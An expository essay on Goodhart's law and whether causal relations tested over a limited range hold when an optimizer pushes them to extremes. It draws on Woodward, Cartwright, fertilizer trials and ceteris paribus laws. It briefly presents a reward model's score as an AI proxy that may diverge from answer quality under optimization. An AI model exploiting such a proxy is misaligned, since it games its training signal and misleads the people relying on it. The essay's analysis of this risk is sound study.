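# Can a relation tested over a limited range be trusted when an optimizer pushes it to extremes?

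## Proxies, interventions and the question of extremes

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. Schools try to raise exam scores because nobody can measure learning itself. AI developers train systems to score highly on a reward model, a second model that predicts what human judges would approve of. People usually check first that the proxy and the goal move together, but optimization can then push the proxy to values where nobody has checked.

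Economists and computer scientists usually call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks wanted a measure of the money supply that they could steer to control inflation. Goodhart tells the story in a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). Each country tended to choose the measure that had until then shown the most stable relation to national income in money terms. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that year, "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is Strathern's 1997 rewording.

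Goodhart meant the line as a joke, with some limited observation behind it and no deeper theory. It describes a tendency and leaves open when the collapse comes and which regularities escape it. Later writers supplied mechanisms. The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant distinguished four in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, worked them out more formally. Garrabrant's examples all use height and skill at basketball:

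- Regressional: choosing the highest proxy values also selects for the proxy's errors, so a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who is 6′3″.
- Extremal: at extreme proxy values the old relation may no longer hold, as with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, who needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the proxy correlates with the goal without causing it, so pushing the proxy does nothing for the goal, as when someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller.
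- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own learn what the proxy is and game it, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Garrabrant thinks the adversarial mechanism is the main one behind Goodhart's original case. Extremal failure is more puzzling because it can happen without anyone cheating, even when everyone understands the causal relations correctly.

### Goal, proxy and discrepancy

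If G is the goal, M is the proxy and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them, then M = G + ξ, with G and M measured on the same scale. Manheim and Garrabrant use this equation for the regressional type and treat ξ as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. A large M then usually comes from both a large G and a large ξ, so G predictably falls short of M.

However, the discrepancy ξ can depend on the state of the world rather than being noise. It can stay close to zero in ordinary conditions and become enormous in strange ones. Checking that a proxy tracks a goal means checking that ξ stays small, or at least steady, in the conditions examined.

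An environment is a setting or data source that differs from the others in some respects, such as a farm, a hospital or a single growing season. The support of a variable is the set of values it takes in the observed data. Testing a relation in more environments does not necessarily widen the support. If a hundred farms all apply between 50 and 150 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, the data cover a hundred environments but only a narrow range of doses.

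### Observing a high value and producing one

A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, the philosopher of science Woodward (2000) supposes that changes in atmospheric pressure are the only cause of both the reading and the storm, and that the reading has no effect on the weather. Someone could then predict storms well by watching the dial, but could not prevent one by moving it.

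In Woodward's version of the experiment, a random number generator with no causal link to the pressure picks a high or a low setting. The experimenter moves the barometer's dial to that setting, nails it in place, and repeats the procedure many times. Because the settings are now unrelated to the pressure, the correlation between readings and storms should vanish.

Nailing the dial in place is an intervention: a change made to a variable from outside that affects other variables only through it. Woodward spells out four conditions for an intervention on a variable X that is supposed to test its effect on Y:

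1. The intervention alone accounts for the change in X.
2. The relation under test predicts that Y will change as a result.
3. The intervention reaches Y, if at all, only by way of X.
4. The intervention does not go along with other causes of Y, apart from those that lie on the path through X.

A drug trial can easily violate these conditions. If the patients find out who is getting the drug, hope may speed recovery independently of the drug, which breaks the third condition. If the treated patients were healthier to begin with, the trial breaks the fourth. A correlation between treatment and something the drug itself does, such as killing a bacterium, is harmless because that effect lies on the path from treatment to recovery. Any process with the right causal features counts as an intervention, even without human involvement, which is why people can speak of natural experiments.

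The distinction also clears up an ambiguity in the sentence "If the reading were falling, a storm would come." It can mean that a falling reading would be good grounds for expecting a storm, which is true, or that forcing the reading down would bring one, which is false. Woodward calls these the passive and the active interpretation, and anyone who plans to intervene on a proxy needs the active one to be true.

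*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a way to recognize causal failure, which disappears when the optimizer only picks among existing cases. Picking the days with the lowest barometer readings from a weather record does produce a list of stormy days. Extremal failure still occurs under selection, since a recruiter who picks the tallest person on record ends up with Wadlow.

A relation is invariant if it continues to hold when its variables or its surroundings change. *Law and Explanation in Biology* (Woodward, 2001) explains why changing only the surroundings is a weak test. Two effects of a common cause stay correlated when something unrelated changes, such as the price of tea, and when the common cause itself changes, but the correlation fails once somebody sets one of the effects independently. A barometer's reading, for example, could keep predicting the weather in town after town as long as nobody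 touched the dial. Woodward therefore uses a stricter notion of invariance, which requires the relation to survive interventions on its own variables.

### A true cause that kills at high doses

Intervening on a proxy shows whether it causes the goal or only correlates with it. Moving a barometer's needle, for example, doesn't change the weather. But a proxy that does cause the goal is not necessarily safe to push to extremes. Fertilizer increases crop yield up to a point, but too much of it damages the crop.

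Experimenters have grown wheat on the Broadbalk field at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, since autumn 1843. Continuous wheat grown there without fertilizer or manure yields about 1 tonne per hectare (Rothamsted, 2006). Plots that received 144 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare together with other minerals yielded about 5 tonnes after a change of variety in 1968. *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK*, which covers the last fifty years of the trial, reports that yields of continuous wheat tended to keep rising up to 240 or 288 kilograms of nitrogen. Because the experimenters set the dose themselves, the trial shows the effect of applying fertilizer rather than only a correlation between fertilizer and yield.

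Yields do not keep rising with nitrogen at every site. *Nitrogen Management of Variety Screening of Winter Wheat Cultivated on Chernozem Soil* reports a trial on black earth in which doses above 120 kilograms per hectare gave significantly less grain than 120 did. Broadbalk's continuous wheat was still gaining at doses well above that.

*Nutrient Removal and Oxidative Response of Barley to Eutrophic Stress* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports a single experiment in which the height of barley seedlings rose and then fell as nutrients increased. The researchers grew the seedlings for seven days in plain water and at five levels of added nitrogen and phosphorus. The plants were tallest at the lowest enriched level, 70 milligrams of nitrogen per litre, and shortest at the highest, 1,120 milligrams. Mortality was also greatest at the highest level, although most seedlings survived. But it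 had already risen above the plain-water rate of 2.7% at 70 milligrams, an increase that someone measuring only height would have missed.

Larger doses of nitrogen can kill every plant. *Early fruiting in Synsepalum dulcificum (Schumach. & Thonn.) Daniell juveniles* reports an experiment on the miracle fruit, a shrub, with ten seedlings per group. Every group got daily watering. Nine seedlings survived with no added nutrients, eight with 1.5 grams of nitrogen each, one with 3 grams, and none with 4.5 grams. In the groups given the same weights of phosphorus or potassium, at most one seedling in ten died. The smallest nitrogen dose did not improve survival, so the experiment shows only the harm from high doses. Evidence of the benefit has to come from trials like Broadbalk.

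*Optimizing safe rates of pop-up inorganic starter nitrogen and potassium fertilizers* (Makaza, Khiari and El Achaby, 2025) describes two causes of this poisoning when fertilizer lies close to seeds. Ammonia gas seeps into the seedling's cells and upsets their acidity, and dissolved salts make it harder for the seed to take up water. Both are separate from the process by which nitrogen feeds a plant, so a yield curve measured over a range where feeding dominates may show little of either effect.

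As a rough example, suppose a farm adviser draws a straight line through the two Broadbalk figures and uses it as a proxy for yield, M = 1 + x/36 tonnes per hectare, where x is the nitrogen dose in kilograms per hectare. (The line overstates nitrogen's effect, since the fertilized plots also got other minerals.) At 144 kilograms, M and the true yield G are both 5 tonnes, so the error ξ is zero. At 1,440 kilograms, M is 41 tonnes, though the field's best yields exceed 12 tonnes only in some years. If the crop dies, G is zero and ξ is 41 tonnes. A program that maximizes M will still rank 1,440 kilograms above 144, and 14,400 above both.

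The causal claim can still be true. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, discuss almost the same relation, an equation in which a plant's height rises in proportion to the water and fertilizer it receives. They accept that the equation explains the plant's height, but note that it holds only over a rather narrow range of conditions. Woodward's threshold for invariance requires only that a relation continue to hold under some interventions on its variables, and the fertilizer relation easily meets it. Continuing to work at any dose is a much stronger property, which a true cause need not have.

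### What passing the tests leaves open

A relation's tested range, T, is the set of interventions and conditions under which people have checked it. Its range of invariance, R, is the set of interventions and conditions under which it holds, whether or not anyone has checked. If the relation has passed every test, then T lies inside R, measurement error aside. When an optimizer picks an intervention e far outside T, the question is whether e still lies inside R.

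Logic alone can't settle the question, because "T lies inside R" is compatible with either answer. If Sun and colleagues had stopped at 70 milligrams, they would have recorded the same heights at the two doses they tried, and those heights would have fitted a curve that rises forever just as well as the real curve, which turns down.

Tests over a limited range still provide some evidence about the extreme. Suppose, for illustration, that we start with a 50% chance that the proxy is a mere barometer, a 25% chance that it is a true cause that stops working somewhere between the tested range and e, and a 25% chance that it is a true cause all the way to e. Good interventions within the tested range rule out the barometer. The other two possibilities now have a 50% chance each, so the chance that the relation holds at e has doubled. That may be enough for a low-stakes, reversible decision.

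More tests of the same kind will not change the estimate any further, because both remaining hypotheses predict success at every tested dose. A curve that flattens near the top of the range might warn of a limit beyond it, though some limits come without warning.

Certifying a relation is more demanding. It means establishing, from tests and stated assumptions, that the relation holds within a stated error for a stated set of interventions. Makaza and colleagues come close to this for maize. They looked for the largest dose of fertilizer, placed right beside the seed, at which seedlings still emerge at 80% or more of the unfertilized rate. For diammonium phosphate, a common nitrogen fertilizer, the limit was 3 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare on fine soil and 0.8 on medium and coarse soils. Fields tolerate far more when farmers spread the fertilizer away from the seed. The researchers specify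 the fertilizer, the soils and the margin, and their result comes from greenhouse pots at about 21 °C.

But the doses they tested were 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 kilograms. The 0.8 figure comes from a smooth curve fitted through those doses, and it is reliable only if emergence changes smoothly between 0 and 5. That assumption covers a gap of 5 kilograms with a measurement on either side, while a claim about a dose far above 20 would need an assumption with measurements on one side only.

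## The range over which a relation is invariant

A relation can be causal and still hold for only a few values of its variables. In Woodward's account, a generalization is invariant if it makes sense to intervene on its variables and the generalization holds under at least some of those interventions, as the fertilizer relation does at moderate doses. The first condition rules out a variable like "species", since nobody has a clear idea of what turning a raven into a trout would involve. Woodward calls the range over which a generalization is invariant its domain of invariance.

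The sentence "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes" falls below this threshold. It would stay true if Mars moved or China changed its leaders, but it fails under every intervention that could test it, because a penny put into the pocket would not become a dime.

Hitchcock and Woodward add a requirement to exclude relations that hold only at scattered points. Their example starts from Galileo's law of free fall, h = at², where h is the height of a drop in metres, t is the time in seconds and a is about 4.9. They then add a product that equals zero at a few chosen heights:

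h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at²

This rigged law is correct only at the chosen heights. Hitchcock and Woodward therefore require a relation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. If X is actually x₀, there must be some distance ε > 0 such that the relation holds whenever someone sets X between x₀ − ε and x₀ + ε.

They set no minimum for ε. A relation qualifies if it holds within 1% of the present value, which doesn't show whether it holds at ten times that value. *Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality* likewise attributes to Woodward the view that causal statements may be true for only a few values. So finding that a proxy causes the goal is evidence about the effects of small changes from the present state, but predicting the effects of large changes requires further argument.

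### Changing the surroundings or the variables

Woodward separates changes in a relation's own variables from changes in its background conditions, meaning everything else. In Newton's law of gravitation, the variables are the force between two bodies, their masses and the distance between them. The background includes the bodies' color, the location of the whole system and stock prices. The law holds under both kinds of change over an enormous range, but many relations hold under only one.

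The Phillips curve may be an example of a relation that survives only background changes. It describes economists' finding that, in many Western economies over about a hundred years ending around 1950, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. The pattern held while much else about those countries changed. If it also held under interventions on inflation, governments could reduce unemployment by letting prices rise faster. The economist Robert Lucas argued that they could not. In Woodward's summary of the argument, higher inflation reduces unemployment only while employers or workers mistake a general rise in prices for a favourable shift in relative prices. Once they understand what is happening, unemployment returns to its old level. The intervention thus changes people's expectations, a background condition on which the relation depended.

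The reverse case comes from Trygve Haavelmo, a founder of econometrics. Speed tests on a flat, dry road could establish a very accurate relation between how far a driver presses the gas pedal and the car's top speed. Woodward points out that this relation may hold however often someone presses the pedal, but that it would be disrupted by a hill, a headwind, different fuel, cleaner spark plugs, or pressing hard enough to break the pedal. A range of invariance therefore has to specify the road, the weather and the engine as well as the pedal positions, because the positions at which the relation holds depend on those conditions.

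### The spring and gravitation

Many springs obey Hooke's law, F = −KX, where X is how far the spring has stretched, F is the force with which it pulls back, and K is a constant for that spring. The law fails if the spring stretches too far. It can also fail for small stretches if someone heats the spring to a high temperature, cuts it with shears, or pulls it in a way that deforms it. So whether the law holds depends on both the value of X and how X got that value.

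Hitchcock and Woodward illustrate the same difficulty with the example of watering a plant. A relation between a season's total water and the plant's height may hold when the water arrives evenly, but pouring most of it on the last day won't make the plant dramatically taller. They suggest replacing the total with a separate variable for each week. Someone who maximizes growth per litre using only the total could stay within the tested amounts and still choose an untested schedule.

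Newton's law of gravitation is less fragile than the spring's law. Within the range where Newton's law holds, it doesn't matter how the bodies came to be at a given distance. The law fails in strong gravitational fields and at speeds close to that of light, so physicists can state its limits briefly. The conditions under which the spring's law fails are many and varied, and Woodward doubts that anyone could characterize them in a simple, informative way. Woodward nevertheless regards the difference between the spring's law and the fundamental laws of physics as one of degree. *Laws* (Woodward 2018) defends the view that laws are themselves generalizations that stay invariant under various sorts of changes.

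The range over which a generalization is invariant differs from its scope, which is the number or variety of actual systems it describes. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine one neural circuit found in animals as different as snails and humans, and another found in a single species of snail. The generalizations about both circuits could hold under exactly the same interventions. Stretching a million springs by 5 centimetres each would show that Hooke's law has wide scope but would provide no measurement at 50 centimetres.

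### Wider ranges and deeper explanations

Hitchcock and Woodward think that to explain something is to show how it would have been different if its causes had been different. On their view, one explanation is deeper than another if it answers more of these what-if questions or, equivalently, if its generalization is invariant under a wider range of interventions. Woodward had already made the same connection in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997).

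Two ranges are easy to compare when one contains the other. Galileo's law works for short drops near the Earth's surface, but fails on Mars and for drops from heights that are large compared with the Earth's radius. Newton's laws cover all these cases because they include the planet's mass and radius as variables, whereas the constant in Galileo's law is correct only for the Earth. Hitchcock and Woodward consider turning background conditions into variables perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation.

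Newton's laws also show where Galileo's law stops working and why, which someone could hardly learn from short drops alone. But the deeper relation has limits too, and anyone who relies on it at an extreme needs grounds for thinking that it still holds there. Hitchcock and Woodward note that in biology and the social sciences, simple generalizations from direct evidence often describe their own narrow range better than deeper theories do. A deeper theory could therefore be less accurate than a simple generalization within the tested range and still predict better outside it.

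The claim about depth is harder to apply when two ranges merely overlap. Suppose engineers have two formulas for a spring's force. Formula A is accurate up to 10 centimetres over a 40-degree span of temperatures. Formula B is accurate up to 30 centimetres, but only over a 10-degree span in the middle of A's. Neither range contains the other, and Woodward accepts that containment gives only a partial ordering.

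Measuring the size of each range doesn't solve the problem. If the engineers multiply the spans, A covers 400 centimetre-degrees and B covers 300, so A's range seems wider. But they could just as well describe each stretch by the energy it stores, which grows with the square of the distance. Squaring the distances gives 100 × 40 = 4,000 for A and 900 × 10 = 9,000 for B, so B's range now seems wider, even though the spring and the formulas haven't changed.

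Counting the interventions under which a relation holds is no better, because every invariant relation would have the same infinite score. *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, a conference abstract, uses the example of a driver moving a gear stick. If the relation between the stick and the gear holds for one movement of the driver's hand, it also holds for infinitely many slightly different movements.

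Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that when the ranges of two relations overlap, it may be reasonable to prefer the relation that is more accurate in the shared region, or the one whose range is more closely centred on the actual values. This advice is sensible for explaining a force that someone has already measured, but less helpful to an engineer who plans to stretch the spring to 25 centimetres. The engineer needs formula B, even if A better explains the force at 5 centimetres.

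Woodward also proposes that some changes matter more than others in a given field. Economists want their basic relations to survive changes in prices and in what people know, but they care little whether those relations would survive brain surgery. By the same reasoning, the changes that matter most for a proxy are the ones its optimizer would make.

Critics doubt that the range over which a relation is invariant is a good measure of explanatory depth. *Invariance and Explanatory Depth* argues that neither the importance nor the variety of the interventions matches our judgments about which explanations are deeper. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, objects that the account would always rank explanations from fundamental physics as the deepest, although other sciences can sometimes provide deeper ones. These are serious objections to using range to measure explanatory value, but they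 do not affect the narrower question of whether a relation will hold under a particular push, which has an answer even if nobody can rank the ranges.

### What Cartwright's theorems assume

Many writers treat invariance under intervention as a mark of a correct causal claim. In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright replies that they use "invariance" and "intervention" in several senses, and that the thesis is false for some combinations of these senses. She defines two versions each of intervention, invariance and causal correctness, which gives eight possible theses, and she settles three of them.

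A small system shows why the definitions matter. Let A be a common cause of B and Y, with

B = 2A + u and Y = 6A + v

where u and v are separate outside influences. Solving the equation for B to get A, and substituting the result into the equation for Y, gives Y = 3B − 3u + v. This equation is true, but it is wrong as a causal claim because B has no effect on Y.

One way to intervene on B is to change u and leave the causal laws alone. If u rises by 1, B also rises by 1, the changes in 3B and −3u cancel, and Y does not change. The equation is still true, so the wrong causal claim passes the test. Cartwright's negative result is that invariance in this sense does not show that an equation is causally correct, since every true equation has it.

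A more drastic intervention removes the law for B and sets B to a chosen value, much as nailing down a barometer's dial fixes its reading. Y still equals 6A + v, but B no longer follows A, so the equation Y = 3B − 3u + v fails for almost every value of B. Cartwright proves that the thesis is right for this kind of intervention. A true equation is causally correct if and only if it stays true when any of the variables on its right-hand side, alone or in combination, are set this way to any of their allowed values.

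The remaining positive result is about testing an equation's predictions without changing the causal laws. If u changes while every other outside influence stays fixed, an equation that credits B with some effect on Y predicts that Y will change, but Y does not. Cartwright proves that an equation that leaves out some causes still has the right coefficients if and only if it passes all tests of this kind. Such tests are hard to carry out because even influences unknown to the experimenter must stay fixed. Cartwright also admits not knowing how to tell whether a real randomized experiment replaces a causal law or only changes a value within the existing system.

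All three results concern deterministic systems with linear causal laws and fixed coefficients. Cartwright calls this extremely restrictive, though not unusual in the literature, and proposes more general systems as the next step. If a system really is linear, one good measurement of a coefficient gives the effect of any allowed change, however large. Linearity justifies this extrapolation to extremes, but the theorems assume it, so they don't apply to a real spring that stops obeying Hooke's law at 20 centimetres.

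Cartwright's first theorem also refers to every value that a variable can take in the altered systems, so an experimenter who has tried five values has not shown invariance in this sense. The theorems connect invariance with causal correctness, but neither provides a way to find the range over which a relation holds.

### The range in the world and the range in the experiments

Scientists often use a relation without knowing exactly where it stops holding. Woodward thinks this is legitimate, because to explain an event they need to know only that it falls within the range of invariance. This works well for explanation, where the event has usually happened already and people can check how the system behaves under similar conditions. But an optimizer may choose a state that nobody has observed, and then it matters a great deal whether that state is within the range.

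Suppose a laboratory has tested a spring at room temperature up to 10 centimetres, and the spring obeys Hooke's law up to 20. The range of invariance, R, then extends to 20 centimetres, while the tested range, T, ends at 10 because the laboratory stopped there. Another test at 15 would extend T without changing R. A test at 25 would show that the law had failed somewhere between 15 and 25, but it might ruin the spring.

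Without such a test, other relations can fit the same measurements, as Hitchcock and Woodward's rigged law illustrates. If the only tested heights are 1, 2 and 3 metres, then h + (h − 1)(h − 2)(h − 3) = 4.9t² fits the results exactly as well as Galileo's law. For a 10-metre drop, Galileo's law gives 1.4 seconds and the rigged law gives about 10. A drop from 1.5 metres would refute this equation, but someone could easily write another that fits that drop too. People reject such equations because of what they know about gravity from other sources, so their confidence about the 10-metre drop depends on that knowledge as well as on the three measurements.

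## Laws with limits: domains of validity and "other things equal" clauses

Galileo's law treats the strength of gravity as constant, so its error grows with the length of the drop. Physicists can calculate that error using Newton's law of gravitation. Gravity is about 0.3% weaker 10 kilometres up than at the ground, and 75% weaker at a height equal to the Earth's radius.

A law's domain of validity is the set of conditions within which it is accurate to a stated tolerance. Ignoring the air, Galileo's law covers drops from up to about 32 kilometres if someone can accept a 1% error in the strength of gravity, but only about 3 kilometres if they can accept just 0.1%. Hüttemann makes the general point in *Invariance, Modality, and Modelling* that the domain shrinks as people demand more precision.

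Many laws outside physics have limits that nobody can calculate in this way. They hold only "other things being equal", and no one can list everything that would make other things unequal.

### Limits that follow from a wider theory

In Newtonian mechanics, a body of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv². Special relativity replaces this with (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The table gives both energies as multiples of mc².

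| Speed as a share of light speed | Newtonian energy | Relativistic energy | Relativistic ÷ Newtonian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 1.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.00500 | 0.00504 | 1.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.155 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 1.294 | 3.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 6.089 | 12.4 |

The Newtonian formula is about 0.75% too low at a tenth of light speed, while at nine tenths the true energy is about 3.2 times the Newtonian figure. At low speeds, the relativistic energy is approximately

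½mv² × (1 + ¾(v/c)²)

so the Newtonian error reaches 1% at about 11.5% of light speed. Batterman (2016), in *Notes to Intertheory Relations in Physics*, recommends describing the Newtonian limit as (v/c)² going to zero, because that ratio is the same in any units.

Tests done only at low speeds would not reveal this. At 1% of light speed the error is under 0.01%, so instruments accurate to 0.1% would not detect it. But anyone who knows the relativistic formula can calculate the error at nine tenths of light speed without accelerating anything. If the Newtonian energy is the proxy M and the relativistic energy is the goal G, the discrepancy ξ is known at every speed, and people can subtract it.

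The ideal gas law is another example. It states that PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of n moles of gas, V the volume, T the temperature and R a constant. This ignores the space that molecules take up and the attraction between them. The van der Waals law corrects for both. For one mole, it is

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

where b depends on the diameter of the molecules and a on how strongly they attract one another. Woodward notes that it holds where the ideal law does, and also in some conditions where the ideal law breaks down.

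At 27 °C, a mole of carbon dioxide in 25 litres is at roughly atmospheric pressure, and the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation (with standard values of a and b) differ by only about 0.4%. If the same gas is compressed into half a litre, the ideal law gives a pressure of about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation gives about 40. The theory of gases doesn't cover the strength of the container, which could also limit how far an engineer can compress the gas.

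Rohrlich and Hardin (1983), in *Established Theories*, define an established theory as a mature one with known validity limits. They argue that a successor theory does not falsify an established one, because those limits protect it. Relativity, for example, gives no reason to stop using ½mv² to calculate the kinetic energy of a thrown ball.

Physicists sometimes expect a theory to fail beyond some limit without knowing what happens there. *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) describes effective field theories, which physicists expect from the outset to break down beyond a certain scale. These theories therefore describe nothing beyond that scale. Woodward gives the similar example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which many physicists expect to fail below an extremely small distance called the Planck length. Adding "above the Planck length" to the theory would mark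 the boundary but not predict what happens below it.

At other times physicists don't know the boundary either. Woodward points out that they relied on Maxwell's equations, the classical laws of electricity and magnetism, long before they could specify where the equations fail. Nobody could calculate that limit until quantum theory arrived.

### Clauses that nobody can complete

Economists hold that, other things being equal, a rise in demand for a good raises its price. Philosophers call this a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes two senses of the phrase, and both apply to this example. In the comparative sense, other causes of the price, such as supply, must stay the same. In the exclusive sense, interfering factors, such as price controls, must be absent.

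Experimenters can test a comparative claim without listing the other causes of the outcome by dividing a sample at random, changing the variable in one group, and comparing the results. Apart from chance differences, the groups are alike in everything else. But a positive result strongly confirms the claim only for the population that supplied the sample. The change may also introduce another cause, as when a new teaching method succeeds because its novelty motivates the teachers.

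Some exclusive clauses are open-ended only because nobody has spelled them out. The philosopher Marc Lange argued that the law of thermal expansion, on which a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, needs an endless list of conditions, such as that nobody is hammering on one end and that no rigid case encloses four of the sides. In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) reply that one condition from physics can replace the whole list, namely that there are no external stresses on the bar's boundary.

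No such condition can be given for "Other things being equal, birds can fly." A bird may have a broken wing, have oil on its feathers or belong to a flightless species, and any finite list of exceptions will be incomplete.

### The charge that such laws are false or empty

Lange set out a dilemma for these laws in 1993 and credited it to the philosopher Carl Hempel. "Birds can fly" is false as it stands, because penguins can't. Adding an "other things equal" clause seems to make it mean only that birds can fly except when they can't, which is true but empty.

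Earman and colleagues think the decisive problem with an "other things equal" law is that nobody can test it. Suppose someone claims that, other things being equal, all Fs are Gs. This does not imply that the next F will be a G, or even that it probably will, because the claim includes no estimate of how often something interferes. If people can check for interference independently, they can write its absence into the law as a condition and drop the clause; otherwise, any prediction rests on an untestable assumption.

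Earman and colleagues still see a use for statements like "Other things being equal, smoking causes cancer." They suggest treating this one as shorthand for a body of precise findings, for instance that smokers are more likely to get lung cancer and that compounds in tobacco smoke make normal cells cancerous more often in the laboratory. It is also good to describe a proxy by precise findings, such as "Scores rose with learning in these forty schools," because "Scores track learning, other things being equal" adds no prediction about much higher scores.

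### Replies to the charge

Lange (2002) replies that even apparently explicit conditions depend on shared background knowledge. Chemists who write "unless the compound is a network solid" rely on a common understanding of what justifies applying that term, much as they do with "other things being equal". On Lange's account, scientists in a field also know which exceptions they can ignore. Island biogeographers hold that the number of species on an island increases with its area, and they don't treat crowded chicken farms as counterexamples. That seems reasonable for their purposes, but an optimizer may produce the cases that a field ignores.

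Other philosophers argue that a missing condition exists even if nobody in the field can state it. Woodward calls such views completer accounts. Jerry Fodor, for example, proposed that a more basic science such as neurology could supply the conditions missing from a psychological law. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compared the "other things equal" clause to a cheque, because people who use it promise that every exception will have an explanation independent of the law.

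This standard lets in too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample "Other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity." It meets the standard because the molecular structure of each non-conducting sphere explains why that sphere doesn't conduct. Woodward's counterexample is the claim that all people with normal brains speak English with a southern US accent, which becomes true if a suitable upbringing is added as a condition. Even where a completer account works, it doesn't help someone avoid an exception if it can explain the exception only afterwards.

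Nancy Cartwright argues that laws with "other things equal" clauses describe capacities. A cause's capacity can be seen plainly when nothing else interferes, and the cause still contributes that capacity when other causes are present. John Stuart Mill had similarly argued that a rising balloon is no exception to the law of falling, because the real law is that heavy bodies tend to fall. Hüttemann (2014) defends a related view in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, arguing that physicists need not list disturbing factors in a law because they have methods for dealing with them.

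Capacities are most useful where people know how to combine them. Forces add, so a physicist who knows every force on a balloon can predict its motion. Studying may have a stable capacity to produce learning, but nobody has a comparable rule for combining that capacity with the exhaustion of a 90-hour week. Critics also object that someone must still specify when a capacity will produce its effect, which brings back the original problem.

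Woodward instead argues that a generalization can explain things even if it has exceptions and is not a law, as long as it is invariant under some interventions. One example is Eric Veblen's study of the *Manchester Union Leader*, a very conservative newspaper, and New Hampshire elections between 1960 and 1972. A shift from below-average to above-average coverage was associated with a 22 percent increase in the vote for the paper's candidate. Woodward thinks this relation could explain election results even though it would probably have failed if the paper had started endorsing liberals.

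This gets around the dilemma, because "the relation holds under some changes in coverage" is a testable claim that exceptions elsewhere don't refute. But researchers still have to find out where the relation stops holding, often case by case. Glymour, in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, argues that people can verify or refute at least some of these hypotheses "in the limit". That means a method of inquiry eventually settles on the right answer as evidence accumulates. But nobody may know when it has settled, and an editor deciding on next week's coverage can't wait for that to happen.

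### Systems of a kind and values of a variable

Galileo's law combines two generalizations, which Hüttemann calls external and internal. The external one covers all freely falling bodies, and the internal one covers all values of time and distance within some range. Dropping lead, wood and feathers down a 50-metre vacuum shaft tests whether the law holds for different bodies, but not whether it holds for a 500-kilometre fall.

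Pushing a relation to extremes mainly threatens its generalization over the values of its variables. A stone that falls 10,000 kilometres is still a freely falling body, and the formula fails only because the distance is too great.

Open clauses usually concern the systems and their surroundings, such as which birds can fly or which markets lack price controls. The separation is not complete, because a large change in a variable can alter the system or its surroundings. Compressing carbon dioxide far enough at 27 °C turns some of it into liquid, and the gas law no longer describes everything in the container. If a government ties teachers' pay closely to exam scores, some teachers may start coaching for the exam, so other things are no longer equal, as they were when little depended on the scores.

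### Limits found before and after crossing them

People can find a law's limit before they reach it if the limit follows from a theory, but if the law has only an open "other things equal" clause, they may find the limit only by crossing it. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each of a parent's two copies of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given egg or sperm cell. Woodward notes that the law doesn't specify its own exceptions, and biologists often have to look for them one population at a time. The geneticist L. C. Dunn discovered that a gene variant behind taillessness in house mice violates the law. Biologists can now allow for that variant, but there may be other exceptions they haven't found.

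Discovering an exception by pushing a proxy too far could damage the goal itself, whereas discovering one in mice does little harm. This risk is one reason engineers leave a margin between the loads they allow and the loads they think a structure can bear.

Most proxies for human goals are probably more like the newspaper's influence on voters than like the Newtonian formula for energy. If people had a theory that gave the true value of the goal in every state, they could calculate ξ and correct the proxy, or optimize the goal directly. They often use a proxy because they have no such theory. No known formula converts an exam score into an amount of learning, or a reward model's score into the real quality of an answer. The political scientist Christopher Achen, whom Woodward quotes, thinks that precise laws in social science are "sure to fail serious empirical tests."

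People can still predict some of a proxy's limits. A teacher can see before setting an exam that it won't distinguish between pupils who all get full marks. A farm adviser who knows how ammonia poisons seedlings can rule out an enormous dose of fertilizer without spreading any. But the adviser can't tell from this alone whether something else would go wrong at a lower dose.

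## What a finite set of environments leaves undecided

People without a theory of a proxy's limits can still collect data from several places and see which relations stay the same. Two statistical methods formalize this approach. Both rest on the hope that a predictor that works equally well in several different environments probably relies on the causes of what it predicts, and will therefore keep working in new ones. Later researchers have calculated how many environments this takes and what other conditions must hold.

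### Searching for causes across environments

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) proposed the first method, invariant causal prediction, in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. It uses the fact that once the values of all of a target's direct causes are known, the remaining uncertainty about the target stays the same when other variables change, as long as nobody interferes with the target itself.

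Suppose an agronomist has records of wheat yield, nitrogen, rainfall and grain sales from several regions. Yield affects sales, and the relation between them changes with the price of grain. The method fits a linear prediction of yield from each subset of the other three variables, including the empty subset. It discards a subset if the fitted weights or the spread of the errors differ between regions by more than chance would explain. It then reports only the variables that appear in every remaining subset. If the remaining subsets are {nitrogen, rainfall} and {nitrogen, sales}, it reports only nitrogen.

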